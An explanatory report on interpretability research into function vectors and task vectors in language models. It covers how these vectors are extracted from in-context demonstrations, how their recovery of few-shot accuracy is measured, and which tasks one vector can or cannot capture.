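# Which In-Context Tasks Can Be Captured by a Single Function Vector, and Which Cannot

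## What is a function vector and how is one tested?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task that it infers from examples in its prompt. Given the text "hot → cold, fast → slow, good →", a capable model continues with "bad". The text doesn't name the task, and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced the term and reported tests of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on over two dozen datasets.

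Each worked pair in such a prompt is a demonstration, and the new input at the end, here "good", is the query. A few-shot prompt contains demonstrations, unlike a zero-shot prompt. In Brown and colleagues' zero-shot tests, the model still got an instruction in plain English, but research on function vectors usually omits it. The zero-shot prompt is then just "good →", so the model cannot tell that the answer should be an antonym.

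In 2023 two research groups independently found that a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, can stand in for the demonstrations. Roughly, researchers run the model on few-shot antonym prompts, copy a vector from its internal activations, and insert that vector while the model processes "good →". The model then often answers "bad". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) concluded in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that in-context learning works by compressing the demonstrations into one vector, which then steers the rest of the computation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built their vector differently and tested whether such vectors are a general mechanism across many types of function.

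That hypothesis is strong, and it has held for some tasks and failed for others, including counting. To see why, we need to know exactly what the two groups copied, where they put it, and what they compared the result with.

### Tokens, layers, hidden states and heads

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Much of the early work used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, 28 layers, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

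Every layer adds something to each hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two kinds of component that do the adding. A feed-forward block works on one token at a time. An attention head reads the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens, gives each of them a weight, and writes a weighted mixture into the state of the current token. So it is the attention heads that move information from one place in the prompt to another. For the last token of a prompt, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is

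$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$ in that layer. After the final layer the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the likeliest token is its answer.

Researchers look for a function vector at the last token before the answer, because whatever the demonstrations contribute to the answer has to reach that token through attention heads. In "hot → cold, fast → slow, good →", that token is an arrow, and the zero-shot prompt "good →" ends in the same arrow. Each component adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can record an output in one run of the model and add it to the total in another.

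### Extracting a task vector

Hendel and colleagues start from a picture with two stages. The lower layers of the model read the set of demonstrations $S$ and produce a vector $\theta$. The upper layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$. If $T$ is the whole model, this amounts to

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning stage and $f$ the stage that applies the rule. An ordinary run of the model gives no guarantee of such a split, since every layer has access to both the demonstrations and the query. The extraction procedure has to force it.

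They do this with a dummy query. To get an antonym vector, they would run the model on something like "hot → cold, fast → slow, tall →" and record the hidden state of the final arrow at some middle layer $L$. That state is the task vector $\theta$. Had the prompt ended in the real query "good", the recorded state might already contain the answer "bad", and the transplant would prove very little. (They also tried blocking the model's attention to the query, and that worked poorly.)

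Next, they run the model on "good →" alone. At layer $L$, they overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers proceed as usual. The demonstrations are no longer in the prompt, but attention heads in the upper layers can still attend to the hidden states of "good". The arrow's own state up to layer $L$ is lost completely, so any other token could have been used in its place.

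The method does not determine the layer $L$, so the group tried a range of layers on a development set and kept the best one, which was at a similar middle depth in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. All 18 of their tasks have single-token answers.

### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues started with a similar method. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to a zero-shot prompt at layer 12 of GPT-J, which produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. So the hidden state did contain information about the task. But it also contains everything else the model has computed at that token, and they wanted to isolate the part that represents the task. They searched only the attention heads, because those move information between tokens. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each layer.

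1. **Average each head's output.** For a task $t$, collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Record what each head writes at the last token and take the mean:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

2. **Spoil the demonstrations.** Make 25 prompts per task in which the answers are in random order, for example "hot → slow, fast → cold, good →". These prompts no longer show any consistent rule, and the probability of the right answer drops.

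3. **Put one head back.** Run a spoiled prompt $\tilde p$ again, but replace the output of a single head with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the right answer $y$ is that head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. If "bad" had a probability of 0.10 on the spoiled prompt and 0.15 after the replacement, the effect would be 0.05.

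4. **Average over tasks.** The mean of this effect over all spoiled prompts $\tilde P_t$ and all tasks $\mathcal{T}$ is the head's average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Big(\underset{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\Big)$$

5. **Sum the best heads.** Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest scores (here $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of heads, no longer a learning stage) and add up their averages for the task in question:

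$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

6. **Add the sum to a new prompt.** At a layer about one third of the way up, which is layer 9 in GPT-J, change the last token's hidden state from $h_\ell$ to $h_\ell + v_t$ and let the model finish.

For GPT-J, the set $\mathcal{A}$ has ten heads, because the gain levels off at about that number on most tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it has 100. No single head is enough, and even the strongest in GPT-J has an average indirect effect of about 0.053. Every task uses the same heads and only their average outputs differ, so in GPT-J the antonym vector and the country-capital vector come from the same ten heads. Todd and colleagues chose the heads using only abstractive tasks, where the model must supply the answer itself, and not extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the input.

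A function vector sums outputs from heads in different layers and is added at a single layer. This is legitimate to the extent that nearby layers share a common vector space, which the model's additive structure encourages. In a check, adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about as well on average, though it did worse on English-to-French translation and better on past tenses.

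In the larger models, the effect of inserting a function vector drops sharply about two thirds of the way up the layers and is close to zero in the last ones. The vector probably triggers a computation that later layers carry out, so a late insertion leaves too few layers to complete it. If the vector simply raised the probability of certain words, a late insertion should work as well as an early one.

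A task vector overwrites the last token's state, including anything the model had already computed there about the query, whereas a function vector adds to that state. This difference will matter for the harder tasks.

Later papers also use the name "function vector" for slightly different things. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, sum the head outputs from a single prompt, without averaging over many, and scale the result before inserting it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, uses the name for the mean few-shot hidden state minus the mean zero-shot hidden state, without selecting heads. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, choose a separate set of heads for each task. They found that function vectors and task vectors behaved alike on Qwen3 models, but they could not get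 function vectors to work on Gemma 3, where task vectors worked well on most simple tasks. When a function vector fails, the cause may therefore be the method used to build it as much as the task.

### When a task admits a compact vector

A transplant inserts a vector of either kind into a prompt that does not demonstrate the task. In this report, a task has a compact vector if inserting one vector at one layer and one token position recovers most of the few-shot accuracy on queries that were not used to make the vector.

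The "one position" condition excludes methods like the one in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which writes a separate vector over every arrow in a prompt with several demonstrations. It may be a better method, but its success would not show that a single vector holds the task. The condition on queries guards against a vector that contains particular answers. As a typical safeguard, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) divides each task's 60 word pairs into 20 for extraction and 40 for scoring, using three different splits.

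"Most" has no agreed threshold. Li and colleagues count a task as hard to transfer if the transplant restores less than half of the few-shot accuracy at every model size, which seems a reasonable lower limit. They express the result as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the transplant}}{\text{accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt}}$$

In Hendel and colleagues' results for antonyms on LLaMA 13B, the model's accuracy is 0.80 with demonstrations and 0.74 with only a task vector. Recovery is therefore 0.74 / 0.80, or about 93%. Few-shot accuracy is the right denominator because a vector taken from few-shot prompts should not be expected to correct mistakes that the model makes even with demonstrations.

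However, the ratio is misleading without the zero-shot accuracy. On LLaMA 13B, the zero-shot accuracy for antonyms is already 0.19. The demonstrations add 0.61 and the vector adds 0.55, about 90% of that gain, so the conclusion stands. On LLaMA 30B, when the task is to give the first item of a list, accuracy is 0.98 with the transplant and 1.00 with the demonstrations, a recovery of 98%. But the zero-shot accuracy is 0.96, so the model repeats the first item almost every time without any help, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about the vector.

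Conversely, recovery can be high even on a task the model does poorly with demonstrations. When asked for the previous letter of the alphabet, GPT-J scores 0.42 with demonstrations and 0.36 with a task vector, which counts as 86% recovery.

Chance is a separate baseline, and it matters most for classification. Suppose a rule sorts words into two equally common labels, and the model reaches an accuracy of 0.80 with demonstrations. If a vector carried the two label words but not the rule, the model would guess between them and score 0.50. Recovery would be 63% (0.50/0.80), even though none of the rule had been transferred. Todd and colleagues set chance at the share of the most common label, or at one divided by the length of the list when the task is to pick an item from a list. They drop tasks on which the model does no better than chance with ten demonstrations.

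The function vector can also be transplanted into the shuffled-label prompts from step 2, which are a much easier setting than zero-shot prompts. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J without the vector is right 5.5% of the time on zero-shot prompts and 39.1% of the time on shuffled ones. Even shuffled answers show what kind of word should come next, and the model can sometimes guess the task from that. The function vector raises these figures to 57.5% and 90.8%. The shuffled prompt already supplies part of what the demonstrations convey, so the 90.8% isn't evidence that the vector replaces them, and the zero-shot figure is the stricter test.

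Accuracies from different papers are also not directly comparable. Todd and colleagues score only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so their 57.5% is already a share of few-shot performance. (Including the other queries changed little.) Hendel and colleagues score all queries, so their figures must be divided by few-shot accuracy to give a similar share. Grading also differs. Li and colleagues require an exact match with one listed answer, which penalises valid synonyms in translation or antonym tasks. This happens both with and without the transplant, so taking the ratio of the two accuracies offsets some of the effect.

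Papers also differ in how they choose the layer. Li and colleagues choose it on 50 queries and report accuracy on the rest. Wang and colleagues report the best accuracy over all the layers and scaling factors they try. The maximum of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so this method somewhat overstates the vector's accuracy. But if a vector fails even under this search, a badly chosen layer is a less likely explanation.

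### Does the model itself use the vector?

A successful transplant shows that the vector is enough to trigger the task, but not whether the model relies on anything like it when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Two experiments address whether it does.

Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the task vector of another. The model mostly followed the vector, even though its upper layers still had access to the demonstrations. With demonstrations of the past tense ("go → went") and a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In the two other pairs of tasks they tried, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

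Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads instead. In 12 models of up to seven billion weights, they scored heads with the procedure of Todd and colleagues and replaced the top scorers' outputs with a fixed average. Few-shot accuracy fell substantially, and more steeply in larger models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In models of over a billion weights, disabling them hurt performance little more than disabling random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed intact. This is good evidence that function-vector heads matter for in-context learning, but weaker evidence that a single vector captures a task, because a head's output varies from prompt to prompt and a model could depend on variation that is lost in an average over 100 prompts.

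## On which simple tasks does one vector work, and how were they chosen?

The first experiments with both kinds of vector used single-step tasks with short answers. Todd and colleagues assembled over 40 such tasks, and Hendel and colleagues assembled 18. The tasks cover word meaning (antonyms, synonyms), translation of single words, facts (a country's capital, an athlete's sport), inflection (past tenses, plurals), letters and their case, and picking an item from a list.

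Todd and colleagues' collection contains both abstractive tasks, such as "France → Paris", and extractive ones, whose answer appears in the query. Some extractive tasks ask for the first, middle or last item in a list of three or five. Others ask for the only item of a certain kind, such as the one fruit in a list of animals, or for the name of the person, place or organization in a sentence. The sentences come from a standard test set for recognizing names, and Todd and colleagues kept only those with a single name of the right kind, so that each query has one correct answer.

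### How accurate are models with the vector alone?

Todd and colleagues report most of their results on six abstractive tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. GPT-J's rise from 5.5% to 57.5% on zero-shot prompts is an average over these six. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the average rises from 8.2% to 83.8%. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, gains no more than GPT-J (from 6.7% to 57.1%), although it is more than three times as large. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were each trained on fewer than 500 billion tokens and Llama 2 on two trillion, so the amount of training may matter more than the number of weights, but three models are too few to settle that.

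With the vector, GPT-J reaches 46.1% accuracy on 34 further tasks, and Llama 2 70B reaches 74.2%. Both figures are about ten points lower than on the six main tasks. The six are somewhat easier than the rest, though Todd and colleagues call them a representative sample.

Todd and colleagues chose the influential heads using abstractive tasks, but vectors built from the same heads for extractive tasks also made GPT-J pick the right item much more often on zero-shot prompts. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 behaved similarly. So the heads that matter for supplying a word also matter for selecting one, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism than success on a few more abstractive tasks would have been.

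GPT-J's scores also vary widely across the six main tasks. With the function vector, it reaches 83.2% of few-shot performance on capitals, 70.5% on capitalization, 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on French translation and 19.7% on past tenses. The last four are below Li and colleagues' limit of one half. The six figures average about 52%, so they probably come from a different run than the 57.5% average.

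Hendel and colleagues report higher recovery. Across their seven models, the task vector keeps around 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while models without demonstrations or a vector get 10–20% of queries right. Their results on LLaMA 13B, averaged within each of their four categories, are as follows.

| Category | Tasks | Zero-shot accuracy | With task vector | With demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
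| Linguistic | Antonyms, plurals, past tense, "-ing" form | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Algorithmic | Next and previous letter, first and last in a list, upper and lower case | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 92% |
| Knowledge | Capital, continent, religion, a person's language | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 90% |
| Translation | English to and from French and Spanish | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 85% |

All four categories do well, but the algorithmic average mixes very different tasks. LLaMA 13B scores 1.00 on giving the next letter of the alphabet with the vector and 0.94 with demonstrations. For the previous letter, it scores 0.34 with the vector and 0.50 with demonstrations. Giving the last item of a list is a fairer test than giving the first, which LLaMA models often do without the vector or demonstrations. On the last-item task, LLaMA 13B goes from 0.07 to 0.70 with the vector, compared with 0.92 with demonstrations.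 The vector takes the 7-billion-parameter version from 0.03 to 1.00, but the 30-billion version reaches only 0.64.

Translation is the weakest task family, and its results depend on the direction. On Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that Hendel and colleagues tested, the vector recovers 93% of few-shot accuracy from Spanish to English, but only 34% from English to Spanish and 47% from English to French. With demonstrations, the model is nearly as accurate into Spanish (0.76) as out of it (0.82), so the vector loses something that the demonstrations provide. LLaMA 13B does not show this drop for Spanish. Todd and colleagues also found low accuracy from English to French, even on Llama 2 70B.

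On GPT-J, Hendel and colleagues recover 90% on capitals and 63% on English to French, while Todd and colleagues get 83.2% and 44.7%. Part of this gap comes from method, since the word lists differ and Hendel and colleagues tuned the layer while Todd and colleagues used a fixed one. These numbers therefore don't show that overwriting a hidden state is better than adding to it.

### Do the vectors work in other prompts?

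A vector that represents a task should also work in prompt formats other than the one it came from. Todd and colleagues built their vectors from prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer, then tried 20 other formats, such as "input: … output: …" or a bare arrow. On zero-shot prompts in these formats, GPT-J scored 40.0% on average with the vector and 6.2% without it. The score with the vector is 17 points below the 57.5% for the original format, and the results vary a lot more between formats, though Todd and colleagues consider the results similar.

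They also put the query word into ordinary sentences. GPT-J completes "The word 'limitless', means" with "without limits". With the antonym vector, it writes "finite", and when the word is "marriage", it writes "divorce". The table compares the zero-shot scores with the range of scores across the sentence templates.

| Task | GPT-J with the vector, zero-shot prompt | GPT-J with the vector, ordinary sentences |
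|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 46.0–67.7% |
| Capitalization | 70.5% | 76.1–97.8% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 56.7–72.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 19.0–51.2% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 16.1–67.2% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 36.0–82.9% |

Without the vector, GPT-J gives the antonym in these sentences at most 2.7% of the time. It names the capital more often, reaching 23.2% on "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", because people do write about capitals in such sentences. The antonym results are therefore strong evidence that the vector works outside the question-and-answer format.

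Two details make these tests more lenient than the zero-shot one. An answer counts if it appears anywhere in the next five tokens (ten for capitals), and Todd and colleagues add the vector at every token the model generates. But the model has to produce the whole answer, so guessing the beginning isn't enough. The past-tense vector seems to capture the task better than its 19.7% on zero-shot prompts suggests, since it scores between 49% and 67% in four of the five sentence templates. It scores lower on the fifth, "When I think of x, I usually", where the model tends to write "think of" first, leaving few of the five tokens for the answer.

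In these sentences, GPT-J with the English-to-French vector sometimes writes the rest of the text in French after translating the single word. So the vector's effect isn't limited to translating one word, and may be closer to an instruction to write in French.

Nadaf tested wording more systematically. He wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, took a vector from one template and inserted it into another. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.74 both in the vector's own template and in the other seven. For past tenses it fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and for English to Spanish from 0.83 to 0.66. It made no difference whether the two templates were in a similar style. But all his templates state the task, as in "The opposite of x is", and Llama gave the right antonym 46% of the time without any vector. The experiment therefore shows that the vector still works when the wording changes,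 but it is weaker evidence that the vector can supply the task by itself.

### What happens when the answer format changes?

Multiple choice is a harder change, since the relation between the words stays the same but the model has to answer with an option's letter. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, categories and past tenses. For each relation, they took a separate vector from each of three kinds of prompt: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions with four options. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

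Opiełka and colleagues found that the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice antonym prompts are almost at right angles, and the same holds for the other relations. Vectors from the same kind of question have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. So the format of the question influences the vector's direction more than the relation it demonstrates, which suggests that the vector doesn't stand for "antonym" as such.

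A second experiment shows how function vectors from different kinds of prompts change the model's answers. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French pairs, then the query "salty". On its own, the model favours the French word for "salty". The function vector from English open-ended antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French antonym prompts raised the probability of the first tokens of French words for "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice prompts added 53 points to the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of an answer like "(d)". No antonym was among the tokens it raised most.

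The vectors still grouped by format after the multiple-choice prompts were changed so that the model had to write out the word instead of its letter. This suggests that the grouping doesn't depend only on letters and brackets.

They also tested single heads with the patching procedure of Todd and colleagues, but averaged each head's output over prompts in one format and inserted it into prompts in another. When patching from multiple-choice to English open-ended prompts, the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. The largest effect in the opposite direction was 0.02. A multiple-choice question requires the model to compare the options and find the matching letter, and a head's average output over open-ended prompts probably doesn't encode that step, since those prompts don't require it. Several of the same heads were influential in both directions, so the formats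 seem to share heads but not what those heads output. A sum of heads might do better than one head, so a vector from open-ended prompts could still work.

The models do have a representation of antonymy that does not depend on the format. Opiełka and colleagues found other heads whose outputs group prompts by relation in all three formats. The vector made by summing these heads' outputs raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in the mixed prompt, whichever format it came from. But it had almost no effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations, so it could strengthen a task already in the prompt but not start one. Function vectors can start a task, and they appear to start it in a given format.

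### Which simple tasks failed?

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on 18 abstractive tasks in GPT-J and list four on which the vectors had little effect: lowercasing a word's first letter, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym, and judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They name no such exceptions for Llama 2 13B or 70B. The higher averages for Llama 2 70B also suggest that some of the failures are due to GPT-J rather than the tasks.

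Hendel and colleagues' results support this for lower case. On GPT-J, converting a capital letter to lower case scores 0.46 with the task vector and 1.00 with demonstrations. Recovery is 74% on LLaMA 7B and at least 94% on their five other models. Model size can't be the reason, because one of those five is Pythia 2.8B, which is less than half the size of GPT-J. Two research groups using different methods and data found GPT-J weak on this operation, yet Hendel and colleagues measured 0.94 on converting letters to upper case. It isn't clear why GPT-J does well in one direction and poorly in the other.

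Synonyms pose a different problem because most words have several, but the dataset lists only one. Todd and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose a single answer where their source had more than one, and checked its choice by hand. A vector can therefore make the model produce a good synonym and still score zero. They show that this happens in translation, where the dataset expects "publicité" for "advertisement", but the French vector also raises the probability of the beginning of "annonce", another correct translation. Newer models do only moderately well on synonyms even with demonstrations. In Nadaf's tests, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scores 0.48 with five demonstrations and 0.44 with a vector, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.58 and 0.36. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and many scaling factors, so his figures are optimistic. On Gemma the vector does nearly as well as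 the demonstrations, so its low score mostly reflects the task.

Neither explanation fits sentiment or athletes' sports, where each query has one clear answer. Decoding a function vector as if it were the model's final hidden state gives a ranked list of words. For sentiment, the top words include "positive" and "negative", and for the sports task they include "basketball", "football" and "soccer". These vectors contain the set of possible answers, but they don't make GPT-J choose the right one.

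To test whether the set of answers is enough, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that yield the same 100 most likely words as the original function vector and inserted those instead. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 44.7% to 4.8% on French translation, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals. A country's name is so strongly associated with its capital that a push towards city names may often be enough to produce the right answer. The high score on capitals is therefore weaker evidence of a transplanted function than the lower score on antonyms.

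### How did the selection of tasks and answers shape the results?

Todd and colleagues dropped tasks that a model couldn't do from ten demonstrations, which removed some informative cases. GPT-J and Llama 2 13B both failed to choose the alphabetically first word in a list. Llama 2 13B also failed to capitalize the second letter of a word. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues report few-shot accuracy on 52 tasks and function-vector accuracy on 40.

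There is a good reason for this rule. If the model answers hardly any prompts correctly, there is nothing to average into a function vector. It would also be unfair to blame the vector for failing at something the model can't do. But it limits the claim. What the experiments support is that function vectors are common among simple tasks that the model can already do from ten examples. Nor are the known dropped tasks a random selection. Choosing the alphabetically first word requires comparing all the words, and capitalizing the second letter requires finding it first, so both need more than one operation. (The composed tasks that Todd and colleagues did test, which select an item from a list and then transform it, also raise the question of multiple steps.)

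The choice of remaining tasks matters just as much. Of the 24 abstractive tasks on the list, 21 map a word, name or symbol to another one. Only three require a judgment about a longer text: sentiment, the topic of a news article, and multiple-choice questions that test common sense. Sentiment is one of the tasks that fail on GPT-J. An average over these tasks is therefore mostly an average over lookups, and would probably be different if half of them had been about sentences.

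The second filter removes queries that the model gets wrong even with ten demonstrations. Todd and colleagues defend it by showing that, on GPT-J, the results without the filter are very similar, with accuracy dropping only slightly on a few tasks. A small drop is what one would expect whenever few-shot accuracy is high. If a model answers 90% of queries correctly with demonstrations, and the vector works on 57.5% of those and on none of the others, accuracy on all queries would be about 52%. The comparison is convincing evidence that the choice of queries within a task hardly matters for the tasks they tested, but it can't show what would have happened on the tasks they dropped.

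The scoring is also lenient. Todd and colleagues count an answer of several tokens as correct when the first token matches, so a model that produces "Pret" gets full credit for "Pretoria". This is harmless when few other answers start the same way. It would be a problem if a tokenizer split "jumped" into "jump" and "ed", because a model that just repeated the verb would be marked correct on the past-tense task. Antonyms and synonyms don't have this problem, since Todd and colleagues kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. Hendel and colleagues avoided it by using only single-token answers. Both sets of results therefore concern very short outputs, a limitation that Hendel and colleagues acknowledge.

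Later work on the same tasks sometimes scores even more loosely. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses the six tasks of Todd and colleagues and checks whether the next token starts with the first three letters of the expected answer, ignoring case. On capitalization, a model that copies the word unchanged therefore scores as well as one that does the task, and the paper notes that its scorer doesn't assess case. Nadaf uses a case-sensitive check for capitalization, on which Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.07 without a vector, 0.41 with one and 0.86 with demonstrations.

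Whether a vector works also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested function vectors, task vectors and a third steering method on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The two vector methods were tested on 11 of the simplest tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. Accuracy with the vectors varied widely between model families and sizes. Across the three methods, a large number of models showed no improvement, even after an extensive search for good settings. The original papers reported clear gains on these tasks, so a vector's success on a task in one model doesn't show that the same task will work in others.

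### What do the successful tasks have in common?

The successful tasks share at least three features, and each could explain why one vector is enough.

The tasks have short answers, usually one word and often one token, so a vector inserted once, at the last token of the prompt, only needs to influence the next token or two. For a longer answer, the model would have to keep following the task after that point. Todd and colleagues' sentence experiments don't test whether it would, because they add the vector again at each new token.

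**The model has already learned the mapping.** France and Paris appear together many times in every model's training data, so the vector may only need to indicate which learned mapping to use. Nadaf found that his vectors' accuracy across tasks correlates strongly with the model's zero-shot accuracy, at 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. Naming the category of a thing ("apple → fruit") is the clearest case. Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.09 with demonstrations and about the same with a vector, while Gemma 2 9B gets 0.92 and 0.90. He concludes that the type of task predicts success only because it indicates what the model can do. But ability isn't always enough. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B spells words backwards correctly 47% of the time with five demonstrations, but 19% of the time with the vector.

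**One example, such as "hot → cold," nearly identifies the task.** GPT-J's accuracy on many of Todd and colleagues' tasks levels off after a few demonstrations, which fits this explanation. By contrast, one example would reveal almost nothing about a rule that sorts words into two groups with made-up labels.

Nearly every task in both collections has all three features, so we can't tell from the successes alone which of them matters. The failures on GPT-J show that having all three isn't enough. Classifying the sentiment of a film review has a one-word answer, the model was trained on many reviews, and a single example such as "An extremely unpleasant film → negative" makes the task obvious, yet the function vector had little effect.

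## How do single vectors fare on a wider range of tasks?

Most tasks in the early collections require a one-word answer, but people usually ask language models for other things, such as rewriting a sentence, sorting a list or judging a text. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) ran the largest test of such requests in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, presented at an ACL 2026 workshop. They built 3,096 tasks from written instructions and tested a task vector for each one on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

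### How did they build and score 3,096 tasks?

They started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions generated by an older OpenAI model. Many entries include an example. In one, the instruction is to rewrite a sentence using hyperbole, and the example changes "The house was very old" to "The house was older than the hills". One example isn't enough for a few-shot prompt, so each instruction needed many more.

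Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, first filtered the instructions. It kept only those that allowed at least 30 clearly different inputs and had answers someone could check. It rejected "Find a good restaurant near the given address" because the answer depends on real-world data and taste. It also rejected a question about the largest city on a continent, because there are too few continents. Two Qwen models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each remaining instruction. The collection is varied, with 178 tasks beginning with "rewrite", 125 with "classify", 110 with "identify", and more than half with less common words.

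For each test, Tikhonov and colleagues drew eight pairs from a task, using seven as demonstrations and the eighth for the query. They transplanted the task vector from the few-shot prompt into a zero-shot prompt with the query and let the model generate its whole answer. They did this ten times per task and averaged the results.

Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so a language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 on format and again on correctness. The format score measures whether the answer is of the right kind. In a classification task, for example, any label gets a high format score, even a wrong one. An answer that only repeats the input gets zero for correctness.

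To choose a layer, they tried every layer on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. The average correctness score peaked at layer 15, about halfway up the model, which matches what Hendel and colleagues found for simpler tasks. The peak was clear for instructions that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze". For "edit" and "describe", the scores hardly changed from layer to layer, so a better choice of layer wouldn't have made the vectors work on those tasks.

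The marks themselves are low. Averaged over the 1,000 tasks, correctness was below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer.

### On which tasks did the vector replace the demonstrations?

To separate the vector's contribution from the difficulty of the task, Tikhonov and colleagues compared each task's correctness mark $c$ in three conditions:

$$\text{gain} = c_{\text{vector}} - c_{\text{zero-shot}}, \qquad \text{deficit} = c_{\text{few-shot}} - c_{\text{vector}}$$

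The gain and the deficit add up to the total benefit of the demonstrations. If a task scores 1 with no help, 7 with the vector and 8 with demonstrations, its gain is 6 and its deficit is 1. An easy task has a small gain and a small deficit, so it doesn't count for or against the vector.

They then looked at two regions of the resulting plot. In one, the gain is large and the deficit small, so the vector works nearly as well as the demonstrations. In the other, the gain is close to zero and the deficit large, so the model can learn the task from the prompt but the vector doesn't transfer it. They give five examples.

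| Task | Input | Answer with the vector | Answer with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | A sentence about a dystopian novel | A French sentence | Nearly the same French sentence |
| Name the topic | World Cup football results | Sports | Sports |
| Rewrite as an imperative | It's crucial to save water. | Save water. | Save water. |
| Sort items by type | Banana, Pen, Shark | The three items, repeated in different orders | Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal |
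| Label parts of speech | We love to travel in the summer. | The same sentence, unchanged | Every word with a label |

The French example shows that one vector can guide the translation of a whole sentence. The result is slightly less faithful than the few-shot translation, since "the novel" becomes "this book".

The three successful tasks each depend on one choice, of language, topic or grammatical mood, that applies to the whole answer. In the two failed tasks, the model must find a separate label for every item, and with the vector it only copies the items. This difference plausibly explains the results, but five illustrative examples can't establish that it does. An experiment in the same paper, on turning descriptions of cars into structured data, also suggests that answers with several parts need more than one vector.

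### Why are the format marks higher than the correctness marks?

With the vector, format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may have identified the task as choosing a class but been unable to recover what each class meant. This explanation fits the failure of Todd and colleagues' sentiment vector on GPT-J and the strong influence of question format that Opiełka and colleagues found.

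However, almost any weak method would show such a gap under these scoring rules. A model that guesses among four topics always gets full marks for format but is right only a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore good evidence that the vectors carry the type of answer, but weaker evidence about why the answers are wrong.

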